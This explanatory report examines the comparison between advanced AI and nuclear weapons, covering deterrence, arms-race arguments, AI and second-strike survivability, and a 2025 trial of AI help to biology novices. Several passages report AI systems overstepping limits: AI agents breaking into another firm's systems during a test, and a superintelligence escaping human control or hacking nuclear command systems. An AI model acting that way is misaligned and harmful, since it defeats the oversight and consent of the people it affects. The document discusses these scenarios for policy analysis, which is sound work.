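# Is AI a strategic threat like the atomic bomb, and how should smaller states respond?

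## What does it mean to treat AI like the atomic bomb?

Scientists, political leaders and the heads of technology companies often compare advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with nuclear weapons. They have also compared it with electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, but Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, judges that the nuclear comparison has prevailed. The comparison influences policy, because a government that sees AI as the next atomic bomb will think about alliances, secrecy, treaties and its own standing much as governments did after 1945. Most governments are far behind the United States and China, which dominate the technology.

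### What the bomb changed

In August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It had developed them in the Manhattan Project, a secret wartime programme whose weapon designers worked under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, New Mexico. No other state had such a weapon until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. Britain, France and China followed between 1952 and 1964.

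Once two enemies had the bomb, its main purpose was to keep the other side from using its own. Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening harm that outweighs the gain, and few harms are greater than the loss of one's cities. But the threat works only if the weapons survive long enough to carry it out. A state that keeps its bombers on a few known airfields may lose them all in a surprise attack, so its enemy has a reason to strike first, and the state has a reason to launch early before it is hit. Both superpowers responded by building a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. They put missiles in hardened silos and in submarines that an attacker could not reliably find. After that, neither could expect to gain by starting a nuclear war, however many warheads it added. Strategists called this balance mutual assured destruction.

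While deterrence concerned states that already had the bomb, the policy for all others was non-proliferation, the effort to stop a weapon or dangerous technology from spreading to more holders. Its centrepiece is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The treaty let the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons in return for undertaking to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members renounced the bomb but kept the right to civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, check that civilian material stays in civilian use. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. These four states also have nuclear weapons, bringing the number of nuclear-armed states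 to nine.

### What the AI terms mean

Developers train an AI model rather than writing it line by line. Computers adjust billions of numerical settings, called parameters, until the model performs well on huge quantities of text, images or tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Training and running such models takes processing power, or compute, which in practice comes from specialised chips in data centres. Klyman and Piliero (2024) estimate in *AI and the A-bomb* that the United States and China together account for more than two thirds of the world's compute.

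Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are kinds of AI that may be built in the future. AGI usually means AI that is about as capable as a human at all kinds of mental work. Superintelligence would surpass humans in nearly every field of thought.

Here, "smaller state" means any country that cannot by itself match the United States or China in advanced AI. This includes Luxembourg, but also Britain and France, which are nuclear powers under the NPT but do not have the same standing in AI.

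Much confusion comes from speakers who don't specify which AI they mean. Some compare the bomb, whose effects on a city are well known, to the models now on sale. Others compare it to a superintelligence whose properties nobody has been able to observe. An argument that is sensible about superintelligence can be silly about current models.

### How the comparison spread

The comparison is older than the current AI boom. Elon Musk, who now heads the AI company xAI, wrote in 2014 that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and he referred back to that post in 2026, as Denver7 reports in *AI industry leaders warn of existential threat*. The comparison entered official debate over about a week in May 2023.

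In *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. This international authority would have the power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment for any project above a set threshold of capability or compute. They wanted smaller projects left alone, and the risks of the models of 2023 seemed to them no worse than those of other internet technologies. They did not propose to stop anyone from building superintelligence, since they thought that this would take something like a global surveillance regime and might fail even then. The nuclear analogy is therefore loose, because the IAEA's inspectors help to keep most states from building the weapon at all under the NPT, whereas OpenAI's authority would supervise those who build superintelligence.

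Eight days later, a one-sentence statement asked the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured researchers in the field. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained in a preamble that they kept the statement short because people found it hard to voice concern about the gravest risks and a succinct text might open the discussion. The signatories endorsed a ranking of dangers that also included pandemics, and someone could sign it without believing that AI resembles a bomb in any other respect.

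The signatories in 2023 had compared AI to nuclear war as something to avert, but within eighteen months the comparison was being used to argue for acquiring AGI first. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, voted unanimously to submit a report with 32 recommendations. The top recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The report defined AGI as systems that equal or exceed humans in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what others call superintelligence. It also called for multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, the top priority for U.S. defence orders, for items that the industry needs.

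Chris Wright, the American energy secretary, took up the phrase on 28 February 2025 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where uranium was enriched for the wartime bomb. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* records his call for a "Manhattan Project 2" and shows Brockman, co-author of the proposal for an AI version of the IAEA, at the same news conference. Wright said it was critical that the United States "wins this race". The policy was more ordinary than the slogan. WPLN's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2* describes a plan to promote nuclear energy at Oak Ridge, mainly to power AI.

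In 2026 the most prominent warnings came from the heads of the AI companies. In January Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's chief rival, Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". In September he called for slower development, after a researcher had left Anthropic with a public warning and OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into another firm's systems during a test. Altman and Musk backed him, Hindustan Times reports in *AI 'doomsday' debate*. Altman said things could go very badly if people lost control of the future to AI, or if one person or company gained too much power, according to *AI-Υπέρ της επιβράδυνσης και ο Άλτμαν* on the Greek news site Reporter.gr. He added that slowing did not mean stopping.

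On 23 September, Altman and Amodei took the matter to the United Nations Security Council, which has long dealt with nuclear disputes. Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The United States opposed a global regulatory body, according to the same article.

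Others in the industry reject the alarm. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, called the worries "made up". Altman's own tone varies with the occasion. In October he said that the benefits of AI justify accepting some harm (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, 2026). People talk this way about cars or nuclear power stations, but hardly about nuclear war.

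Company heads see unreleased AI systems before anyone else does, which is a reason to listen to their warnings. But they also have something to sell, and a product that might endanger humanity sounds very powerful. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raises the question of what the companies stand to gain. Neither their access nor their commercial interest settles whether the warnings are true, so the claims need to be tested on evidence other than the standing of the people making them.

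Unlike in the nuclear case, the people issuing the warnings are private executives. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear launch. Gibbons sees a parallel in the heads of AI companies, who each decide alone whether to release a model that could eventually contribute to harming millions of people. But a missile kills within the hour on one person's order, while a released model does damage later, through whoever chooses to misuse it.

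### What researchers have made of the analogy

Academics have worked on the comparison for about a decade. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 of their works. She searched two scholarly databases, preprints and the web for English-language texts that paired AI with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", then followed up their reference lists. She kept texts that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She left out those that discussed the analogy without working through a nuclear case or theory, and those that made no recommendations for AI. Her sample will therefore tend to exclude critics who argue only that the comparison is worthless. The review is good evidence of how researchers use nuclear history, but not of how often the comparison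 holds.

The "nuclear analogy" is several analogies, which compare AI with different things. Hatz sorts the works that use them into four problem areas. Those on early development and governance look at the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first attempts at international control after the war. Those on international security discuss deterrence, races and strategy. A large group covers international institutions and agreements, and the IAEA is both the model it proposes most often and the one it criticises most. The newest group, on domestic safety regulation, looks at how nuclear power stations are inspected and who pays after an accident, and hardly discusses the bomb.

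Her central finding is that an analogy can be useful without close similarity. Writers can use concepts from nuclear strategy to state exactly where AI differs. One adaptation is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed balance in which states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Nuclear history also provides warnings. Toby Ord, whose work she covers, notes that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, and concludes that nobody should put off AI safety research in the hope of keeping a long secret lead. Boudreaux and colleagues, also in her sample, argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an interest in limiting the further spread of nuclear weapons. They do not yet find those conditions in AI. Nuclear history can also make bold ideas about AI easier to discuss, because after 1945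 serious people proposed something equally bold, handing the most dangerous nuclear activities to an international body, although the great powers never did it. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) draw a more modest lesson from the same decades, that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks.

This is a sound defence of the analogy as an aid to thought, but it does not cover how Wright and the commissioners used it. They argued that because the United States raced for the bomb, it should race for AI. Hatz herself grants that transferring a policy directly from one case to another requires close similarity between them. The scholars she reviews tend to refuse the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology, used across the whole economy like electricity, rather than a single kind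 of weapon. Klyman and Piliero, however, do list arms races among the similarities. Scholarship also cannot settle which outcomes of the nuclear age were luck, because there has been only one and nobody can rerun it.

### Four claims inside one comparison

People who say that AI is like the atomic bomb may be asserting any of these:

- AI can give decisive power. The state that leads in it could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals.
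- AI can do mass harm, on a scale comparable with nuclear weapons, through misuse, accident or loss of human control.
- Governments can control the spread of AI, as they have largely controlled the spread of the bomb.
- States must therefore race to build the most advanced AI before their rivals do.

Many people in the debate accept one of these and reject another. Klyman and Piliero accept that AI poses catastrophic risks but doubt that governments can keep capable models from spreading, because a model is software and the same model can help a chemist find a drug or a terrorist find a nerve agent. So they would regulate conduct, and their precedent is the 2015 pledge in which Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping renounced cyber operations to steal intellectual property, although the United States and China both kept the ability to mount them.

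Bengio accepts that AI could cause mass harm but rejects the race. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes him telling the Security Council that the race "is not a law of nature; it is the product of choices". Donald Trump comes close to the reverse. The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* reports that at the United Nations a day earlier, he promised to keep the American lead over China, refused any "globalist scheme" of control, and compared AI to the Industrial Revolution. A government can want to win a race for AI for economic reasons alone, without seeing AI as anything like the atomic bomb.

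Decisive power is a reason to race only if three other conditions hold. First, coming second must be ruinous, yet the Soviet Union got the bomb four years after the United States and still gained a deterrent. Second, rivals must be unable to agree on limits and verify them. Third, rushing must not cause the very harm that makes the technology frightening. AI may be worse than the bomb on this third point. A warhead does not act on its own, so the winner of a nuclear race controls its weapons, whereas Amodei and Altman both warn that developers could lose control of their AI systems.

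If a few governments can keep advanced AI from everyone else, leading becomes more valuable, because the leader can stop others from catching up. But the same control would also make a treaty workable, which would remove much of the reason to race.

To justify racing, a smaller state must also believe it could finish soon enough for the result to matter. A Canadian or Dutch minister might agree with the commissioners about the power of AGI and with Amodei about its dangers, and still conclude that racing the United States and China would waste money. Most governments reached a similar conclusion about the bomb, including a few that had already begun to build one or had nuclear weapons on their territory.

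## Could AI give one state a decisive advantage over all others?

Once both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive an attack, extra warheads gave neither much advantage. People who expect AI to turn out differently usually argue that AI, unlike an atomic bomb, can help to design a better version of itself, so a state that got ahead might keep getting further ahead.

### How a small lead could grow

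The full argument starts with AI taking over part of the work of AI research, which speeds up the research. The better systems that result take over more of the work, so research accelerates further. This feedback loop is usually called an intelligence explosion. On this argument, a state that enters the loop a few months before its rivals pulls away from them because it is already progressing faster when they enter. It then uses its AI for cyber operations, weapons design and production until its rivals can no longer resist.

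Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe much of this chain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), although they think racing is a mistake. They note that the loop could run through hardware as well as software, since AI may help engineers design better chips and make more of them, and each success attracts more investment. They quote the researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think continued scaling would probably pack a century of technological progress into a decade.

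In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked American senators what Washington would do if a company announced that its next model could match a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. Mitre, a vice president of the research institute RAND, warned that such a model might be good enough at finding weaknesses in an enemy's computers to permit a "splendid first cyber strike".

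The beginning of the chain has the most evidence behind it. Coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that this is "arguably" an early stage of the loop. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), reports that developers built today's largest models with more than ten billion times the computing used for the largest of 2010, and that performance improved steadily along the way. But bigger budgets and more chips could produce this trend even if AI contributed nothing to its own development.

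A large contribution from AI also doesn't guarantee that progress will keep accelerating. Suppose that capability, by some measure, doubles in four months, and each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before. Ten doublings would take about 18 months, compared with 40 months at a steady pace. But researchers use up the easy ideas first, so each doubling could instead take longer than the last. If each took 10% longer, ten doublings would take more than five years, even with AI doing much of the work.

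So the share of research that AI performs doesn't show whether progress is accelerating. AI could write nearly all the code in a laboratory whose progress stays steady, because experiments still have to wait for chips or because harder problems absorb the extra effort. Showing acceleration would require a doubling time that keeps shrinking because of AI's own contribution, and nobody has yet shown that. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, in which more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. That forecast depends on AI reaching that level, which the same experts, taken together, gave a 50% chance of happening by 2047.

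To keep its advantage, the leading state must also protect its models from theft. A chapter on unbridled competition in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that AI companies are far from able to stop skilled state hackers from stealing their models. On that view, other states would stay close behind the United States, limited mainly by how much compute they had to adapt and run the stolen models. A state with few chips can run only a few copies of a stolen model, so theft narrows a lead in knowledge more than a lead in output.

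The chain also assumes that the winning state controls what it has built. Rendall and colleagues think the most neglected danger of a race is that a superintelligence could escape control and end up in charge itself. In that case, no state would hold the decisive advantage.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

If capability doubles every *d* months and the follower is *m* months behind the leader on the same curve, the leader's capability doubles *m/d* times in those *m* months. The leader is therefore 2^(*m/d*) times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every four months, a four-month lead makes the leader twice as capable. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader 2^4, or 16, times as capable.

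If the doubling time is steady, the factor stays the same. A follower that is half as capable as the leader today will still be half as capable in three years, though both will be much more capable than they are now. The factor grows only if the leader's doubling time shrinks, so this step of the argument depends on an acceleration that nobody has yet shown. If progress levelled off, the follower would reach the same plateau *m* months later and the factor would drop to 1.

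Current gaps are about this size. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* cites estimates that China's open models are three to seven months behind the best American models. If capability doubles every four months, the American models are 1.7 to 3.4 times as capable, but if it doubled every month, they would be 8 to 128 times as capable. This is why people who expect an intelligence explosion worry about gaps that others consider trivial.

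One common measure of a model's capability is the length of the tasks it can complete, in hours of a skilled person's work. If the leader's model can manage 40-hour tasks and the follower's 20-hour tasks, the leader does not have twice the military power. If planning a cyberattack takes 15 hours of skilled work and designing a sensor that finds submarines takes 10,000, both models can do the first and neither can do the second. The follower might also own more chips and run ten times as many copies of its model.

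The formula can also understate a lead. If a 30-hour task happened to open every secure network in a rival's defence ministry, a twofold lead would be a large advantage, at least until the follower caught up a few months later. Military power depends on which tasks a model can do, how much those tasks matter, and the satellites, missiles and factories needed to act on the model's output.

### Could AI disarm a nuclear-armed state?

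A state that loses the AI race may still have nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, ask whether AGI will break the deterrence that has kept the superpowers out of total war. If it doesn't, even a very large lead in AI would give a state only a limited advantage over nuclear-armed rivals.

In the Perry World House volume, the political scientist James Fearon uses North Korea to explain that limit. North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and a minuscule economy. Before 1945, such a state would have been helpless against a determined great power unless it had a great-power ally. Today its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, and it has kept them despite the vast American advantage in warheads and wealth. Fearon compares a conflict between major powers in the pre-nuclear world to a wrestling match, which size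 and strength decide. He compares one between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weak state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a strong one. Economic growth from AI would make a state stronger, but that would not help it much in a conflict with another nuclear state.

To gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival, a state would have to remove the rival's ability to retaliate. *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (Winter-Levy and Lalwani, 2025) examines three ways to do this: find and destroy all the rival's weapons at once, cut the communication links that carry its launch orders, or build defences that stop whatever it fires.

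Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy explains that seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies depend on sound, which currents and background noise distort. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another underwater. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, instruments that detect the magnetic disturbance of a steel hull, and satellites that detect surface wakes. But searching tens of millions of square miles would take enormous numbers of underwater drones, most of which have little endurance, and some of the sensors would have to sit in waters where the defender could sabotage them. The defender can also jam signals or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

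However, submarines may not always be safe in the oceans. From the 1960s to the 1980s the United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough to destroy them all. The Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

On land, China and Russia move nuclear missiles around on large trucks. AI is better suited to finding these, because the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and software can learn what a launcher looks like from parades in Beijing. If an attacker can narrow a truck's location to a small enough area, it can bombard the whole area, and the smaller the area, the fewer warheads it needs. The countermeasures are cheap. Lalwani mentions nets over roads and dummy vehicles, and in a crisis a state could blind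 satellites and move its launchers unobserved.

An attacker would have to destroy every target at once, which would be hard even with excellent tracking. Suppose it had a 99% chance of destroying each of 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers. If the chances were independent, it would destroy them all about one time in three. In reality they would not be independent, because a decoy that fooled the system once would probably fool it again. A single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. The attacker also could not rehearse against the real targets. Lalwani wonders whether a president would believe advisers who said they were certain their AI had found every Chinese weapon.

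An attacker might instead block the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy thinks AI-assisted hacking is the most plausible way to do this, and also the hardest for outsiders to assess. AI would do little against command bunkers 700 metres underground, which rely on rock rather than secrecy for protection. Governments have also prepared for losing contact with their leaders. British submarines carry a letter of instructions from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he judges that an attack has destroyed the country, and the Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, to trigger retaliation if its leadership was dead. A cyberattack might delay a response and buy time for strikes on the weapons themselves. But the attacker would need lasting access to networks that its rival guards more closely than almost any others, and if the rival discovered the intrusion, it could take it for the start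 of a nuclear war.

A missile shield has to detect a launch, track possibly hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound and hit them, all within half an hour. AI could sort warheads from decoys faster and predict their paths better. But it would learn to do this from data on the enemy's missile tests, which the enemy can stage to mislead it. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but would certainly not stop Russia's. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Fearon adds that a state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs.

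AI might make all these obstacles cheaper to overcome. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes an economic case for worry. Missile defence has been uneconomic because an interceptor costs more than the missile it stops. In Pimpale's example, the interceptor costs $10 million and the missile $1 million. He expects AI-assisted research to cut the cost of military hardware by an order of magnitude by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford radar satellites that watch the oceans continuously, underwater drones that follow each submarine, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, while the laggard would still pay the old price for each new silo. He adds that accurate, low-yield warheads might keep deaths in the tens of thousands, which would weaken the moral barrier to a first strike.

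This argument is stronger than most because it relies only on known technology becoming cheaper. Pimpale supports its figures with the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and development makes up 28% to 48% of spending and administration another 21% or 22%. If AI eliminated both, the cost of making and launching the product would remain, and total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. A tenfold saving would require AI to remove two thirds to four fifths of production costs as well. Pimpale expects some of that, since much of a component's price pays for engineering and testing. He says that a star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 but contain parts worth a few thousand dollars.

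His missile example makes the interceptor cheaper than the missile by assuming that its cost falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. With the tenfold fall he forecasts, an interceptor would cost as much as the missile, and the enemy could still add decoys that cost far less than either. Costs could shift a long way in the leader's favour without making a shield reliable. Pimpale also concedes that a laggard could respond in other ways, from expanding its arsenal to sabotaging the leader's AI before the gap became too wide. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of his argument, concludes that only the United States and China could plausibly attempt such a programme.

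Strategists disagree about how much a state would gain by destroying most, but not all, of an enemy's nuclear weapons, and better AI will not settle the disagreement. Most academic theorists think that destroying 90% of Russia's weapons would gain the United States little, because the remaining 10% could still devastate it. On this view, AI would have to work almost perfectly before it gave any state decisive power. American policy, however, has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that an enemy who knows this will take American threats more seriously. If so, a large improvement from AI could change who backs down in a crisis well before any state could win a nuclear war.

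The speed of progress also matters. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, which would fit a century of progress into the decade to 2040. Before the last of the twelve planned US Columbia-class submarines first deployed, undersea science would be fifty years beyond the level once expected by the time that submarine retired. They offer this as an illustration, and faster progress could also give submarines better ways to hide. West Point's Modern War Institute likewise argues that AI could improve deception in general, for example by directing fleets of underwater drones that imitate submarines, so a lead in this contest might be brief and hard to recognise. But submarines take years to replace, while software for reading old satellite data could improve in weeks without the other side noticing. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that progress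 would create dangerous periods if it outpaced rivals' ability to adapt, which is the largest exception to their case.

One can imagine a superintelligence that solves all these problems at once. Fearon considers an AI that hacks nuclear command systems, which a state could counter by disconnecting them from outside networks, and then an AI that brainwashes the officers in charge. At that point, he remarks, nuclear weapons may not be among the five biggest problems. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a milder version seriously, in which AI helps an aggressor manipulate the other side's decisions or weaken it in steps too small to justify nuclear war. The second method needs no brainwashing, and deterrence has never worked very well against attacks below the threshold of retaliation.

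Fearon also proposes limits on what any intelligence could do. It could not predict which line of attack a general would choose by tossing a coin in private, because it would lack the information, and it could not calculate how a war among millions of people and machines would end. These limits are sensible, but they only rule out certainty, and a reckless leader may act without it.

Almost all of this concerns states with nuclear weapons. Countries such as Brazil and Indonesia have none, so they could not threaten nuclear retaliation if AI gave the United States or China overwhelming means of sabotage or coercion. A state with a nuclear-armed ally would depend on that ally's willingness to take risks for it. An advantage that is far from decisive between the United States and China might therefore still be decisive against most other states.

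### What the American monopoly achieved

For four years after August 1945, only the United States had the atomic bomb. If being the only state with a revolutionary technology gave it the power to impose its will on others, the United States should have had that power during those years.

There is rather little evidence that America's monopoly on the atomic bomb, which lasted from 1945 to 1949, gave it a decisive advantage. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy and went on building its own bomb. It installed communist governments across eastern Europe, and in June 1948 it closed the land routes to West Berlin. President Harry Truman sent bombers of the type that had attacked Hiroshima to Britain, but he broke the blockade by flying in food and coal. The monopoly may still have helped. Soviet forces harassed the transport aircraft but did not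 shoot them down, and America could promise to defend western Europe even after bringing most of its army home. Nobody knows whether Stalin would have gone further if America had not had the bomb.

So the monopoly helped somewhat to deter attack but did very little to make a rival give things up. Winter-Levy offers political reasons. American leaders did not believe the public would accept an unprovoked nuclear attack, and they did not want another war or to be seen as the aggressor. There was also a military reason, since the stockpile was small at first and the Soviet Union was very large. Japan did surrender after the atomic bombings, but it was already close to defeat, and the United States had used the weapon rather than only threatening to.

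The nuclear monopoly may understate how useful an AI lead could be. The bomb was a clumsy tool of coercion because it could only be used to kill a great many people. An AI lead might allow more limited coercion, such as switching off a port or a payment system for an afternoon, and a government that would never bomb a city might use it freely. But Winter-Levy notes that overwhelming technological superiority did not bring the United States victory in Vietnam or against the Taliban, though neither opponent had nuclear weapons. A superior power can do great damage to a society and still not get the government it wants there.

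A monopoly in AI would also be harder to detect. The Modern War Institute recounts how American and British weather aircraft caught radioactive traces of the first Soviet test on paper filters, and how some officials in Washington still refused to believe that the American monopoly was over. No comparable method can detect superintelligence, so a government might not know that its rival had it, and might not be sure that it had it itself. To coerce a rival, the leading state must reveal enough of its power to be believed, but the rival then learns what to defend against.

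### The slower account

All the scenarios so far treat AI as something a state acquires, like a bomb. The rival account treats it as a general-purpose technology whose strategic value grows continuously as people put it to use, so there is no point at which one state has finally won. A state that uses AI well in its ministries, factories and armed forces becomes somewhat stronger each year. A state that invents the best model but uses it badly may fall behind one that bought a slightly worse model and reorganised its offices to use it well.

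According to the Modern War Institute, the scholar Jeffrey Ding argues that technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread, and that a state's ability to absorb them at scale often mattered more than its ability to invent them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products and from the slow process of getting people to adopt them.

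Pruet and colleagues collect older examples. The marine chronometer, a clock for commercial shipping, let navigators work out their longitude, and European navies could soon threaten countries that had been safe from them. Steamships and quinine extended the reach of European armies. No country won a race for quinine, yet these technologies shifted the balance of power more than most weapons did. This history is also a reason not to be complacent, since the gradual spread of steamships would have been little comfort to the people attacked with them.

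What has happened so far fits the slower account fairly well. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million specialised AI chips, which can produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written. They acknowledge that this output has not changed the foundations of national power. They think either the models are not yet good enough or nobody has found the right way to use them, much as factory owners at first replaced steam engines with electric motors but left the rest of the factory unchanged. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told them that the military effect of AI depends mostly on assimilation, and that an unprepared military would be unable to use the AI available to it.

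Armed forces are slow to adopt new technology. According to The Cipher Brief, a lead of a few months in models means little if a military takes years to turn a model into a battlefield advantage. Fearon argues that even if AI produced a brilliant design for a drone swarm, people would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of small production decisions, and then persuade officers with conflicting interests to change how they fight.

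Those who expect a decisive advantage have a serious reply, which is that AI could speed up its own adoption. Every earlier general-purpose technology, including electricity, depended on people to invent the products around it, write the manuals and train the workers. Automated researchers could do much of that work. If AI can speed up AI research, perhaps it can also speed up the redesign of a factory. Past rates of diffusion would then be a poor guide, because they reflect how long humans needed. Pimpale makes a modest form of this argument when he describes one engineer who hands most of a team's work to AI agents but still handles the experiments and meetings.

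However, the experiments and the meetings may well be the slow part. An AI can design a hundred interceptors overnight, but someone must still test-fire them. A ministry can receive a perfect plan for its own reorganisation and still spend two years debating it. Automation would remove some delays, but those that remain would limit how much faster the whole process could run. If research took up half of a ten-year weapons programme and AI eliminated that half, the programme would still take five years, giving a rival that long to notice it.

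Cyber operations are the most likely exception because they involve software acting on software. An attack on another country's networks needs no new factory and little retraining, so Mitre's million programmers could do damage long before any army had reorganised itself around AI. Defenders would also use AI to find and repair their weaknesses, and neither Winter-Levy nor anyone else can say whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. But someone has to install the repairs, and a hospital or water company with a small budget may take months to do it. A smaller state with old systems and few specialists could therefore suffer from another country's AI lead even if that lead didn't change the balance of power between the United States and China.

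## Could AI do harm on the scale of nuclear weapons?

The atomic bombs of August 1945 killed tens of thousands of people instantly, and many more died later from burns and radiation. AI has done nothing comparable, but some technology leaders and researchers think it could do worse. Cho's *AI’s dangerous rush is already raising alarms* reports that Bill Gates told NBC that AI is "certainly" powerful enough to cause an event that kills a billion people. Two researchers give odds in Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment*. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who tests whether models do what their developers intend, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, thinks there is about a 50% chance that superintelligence kills us all.

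These figures are personal judgements. *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (Garton Ash, 2026) reports that Hinton also says 50%, "because I haven't got a clue how to estimate the real number". It is more useful to ask how the deaths would happen. Unlike a warhead, which carries its own destructive energy, AI has to work through something else, such as a person in a laboratory, a computer network or a government that relies on it. The harm could come from deliberate misuse, AI systems that escape human control, or slow damage to the institutions that hold a society together.

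### Misuse in biology

A pathogen is the weapon that could most plausibly do more harm than a nuclear bomb, because a single release can spread around the world, while a warhead destroys one area. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people without anyone intending it. Most people who might want to start a pandemic can't do the laboratory work, and the fear is that AI could teach them.

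AI models already beat experts on some written biology tests, but these tests don't show whether a beginner can follow a model's advice in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

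The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Over the weeks, the people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

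AI did not give novices the skills of a virologist in 2025, but so few people finished that the trial could not have ruled out a large effect. On the main measure alone, the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The models are also more than a year old, and the trial provides no evidence about trained scientists, who may know better what to ask.

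The trial also could not measure how many people would try, because Hong and colleagues assigned every participant to make the attempt. The number of successful attackers is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate. If AI raised the success rate 1.4 times and also tripled the number of attempts by persuading more people that they could do the work, successes would rise 4.2 times. However, the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, and a participant who finished every task would still have been a long way from a weapon.

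### Attacks on computer networks

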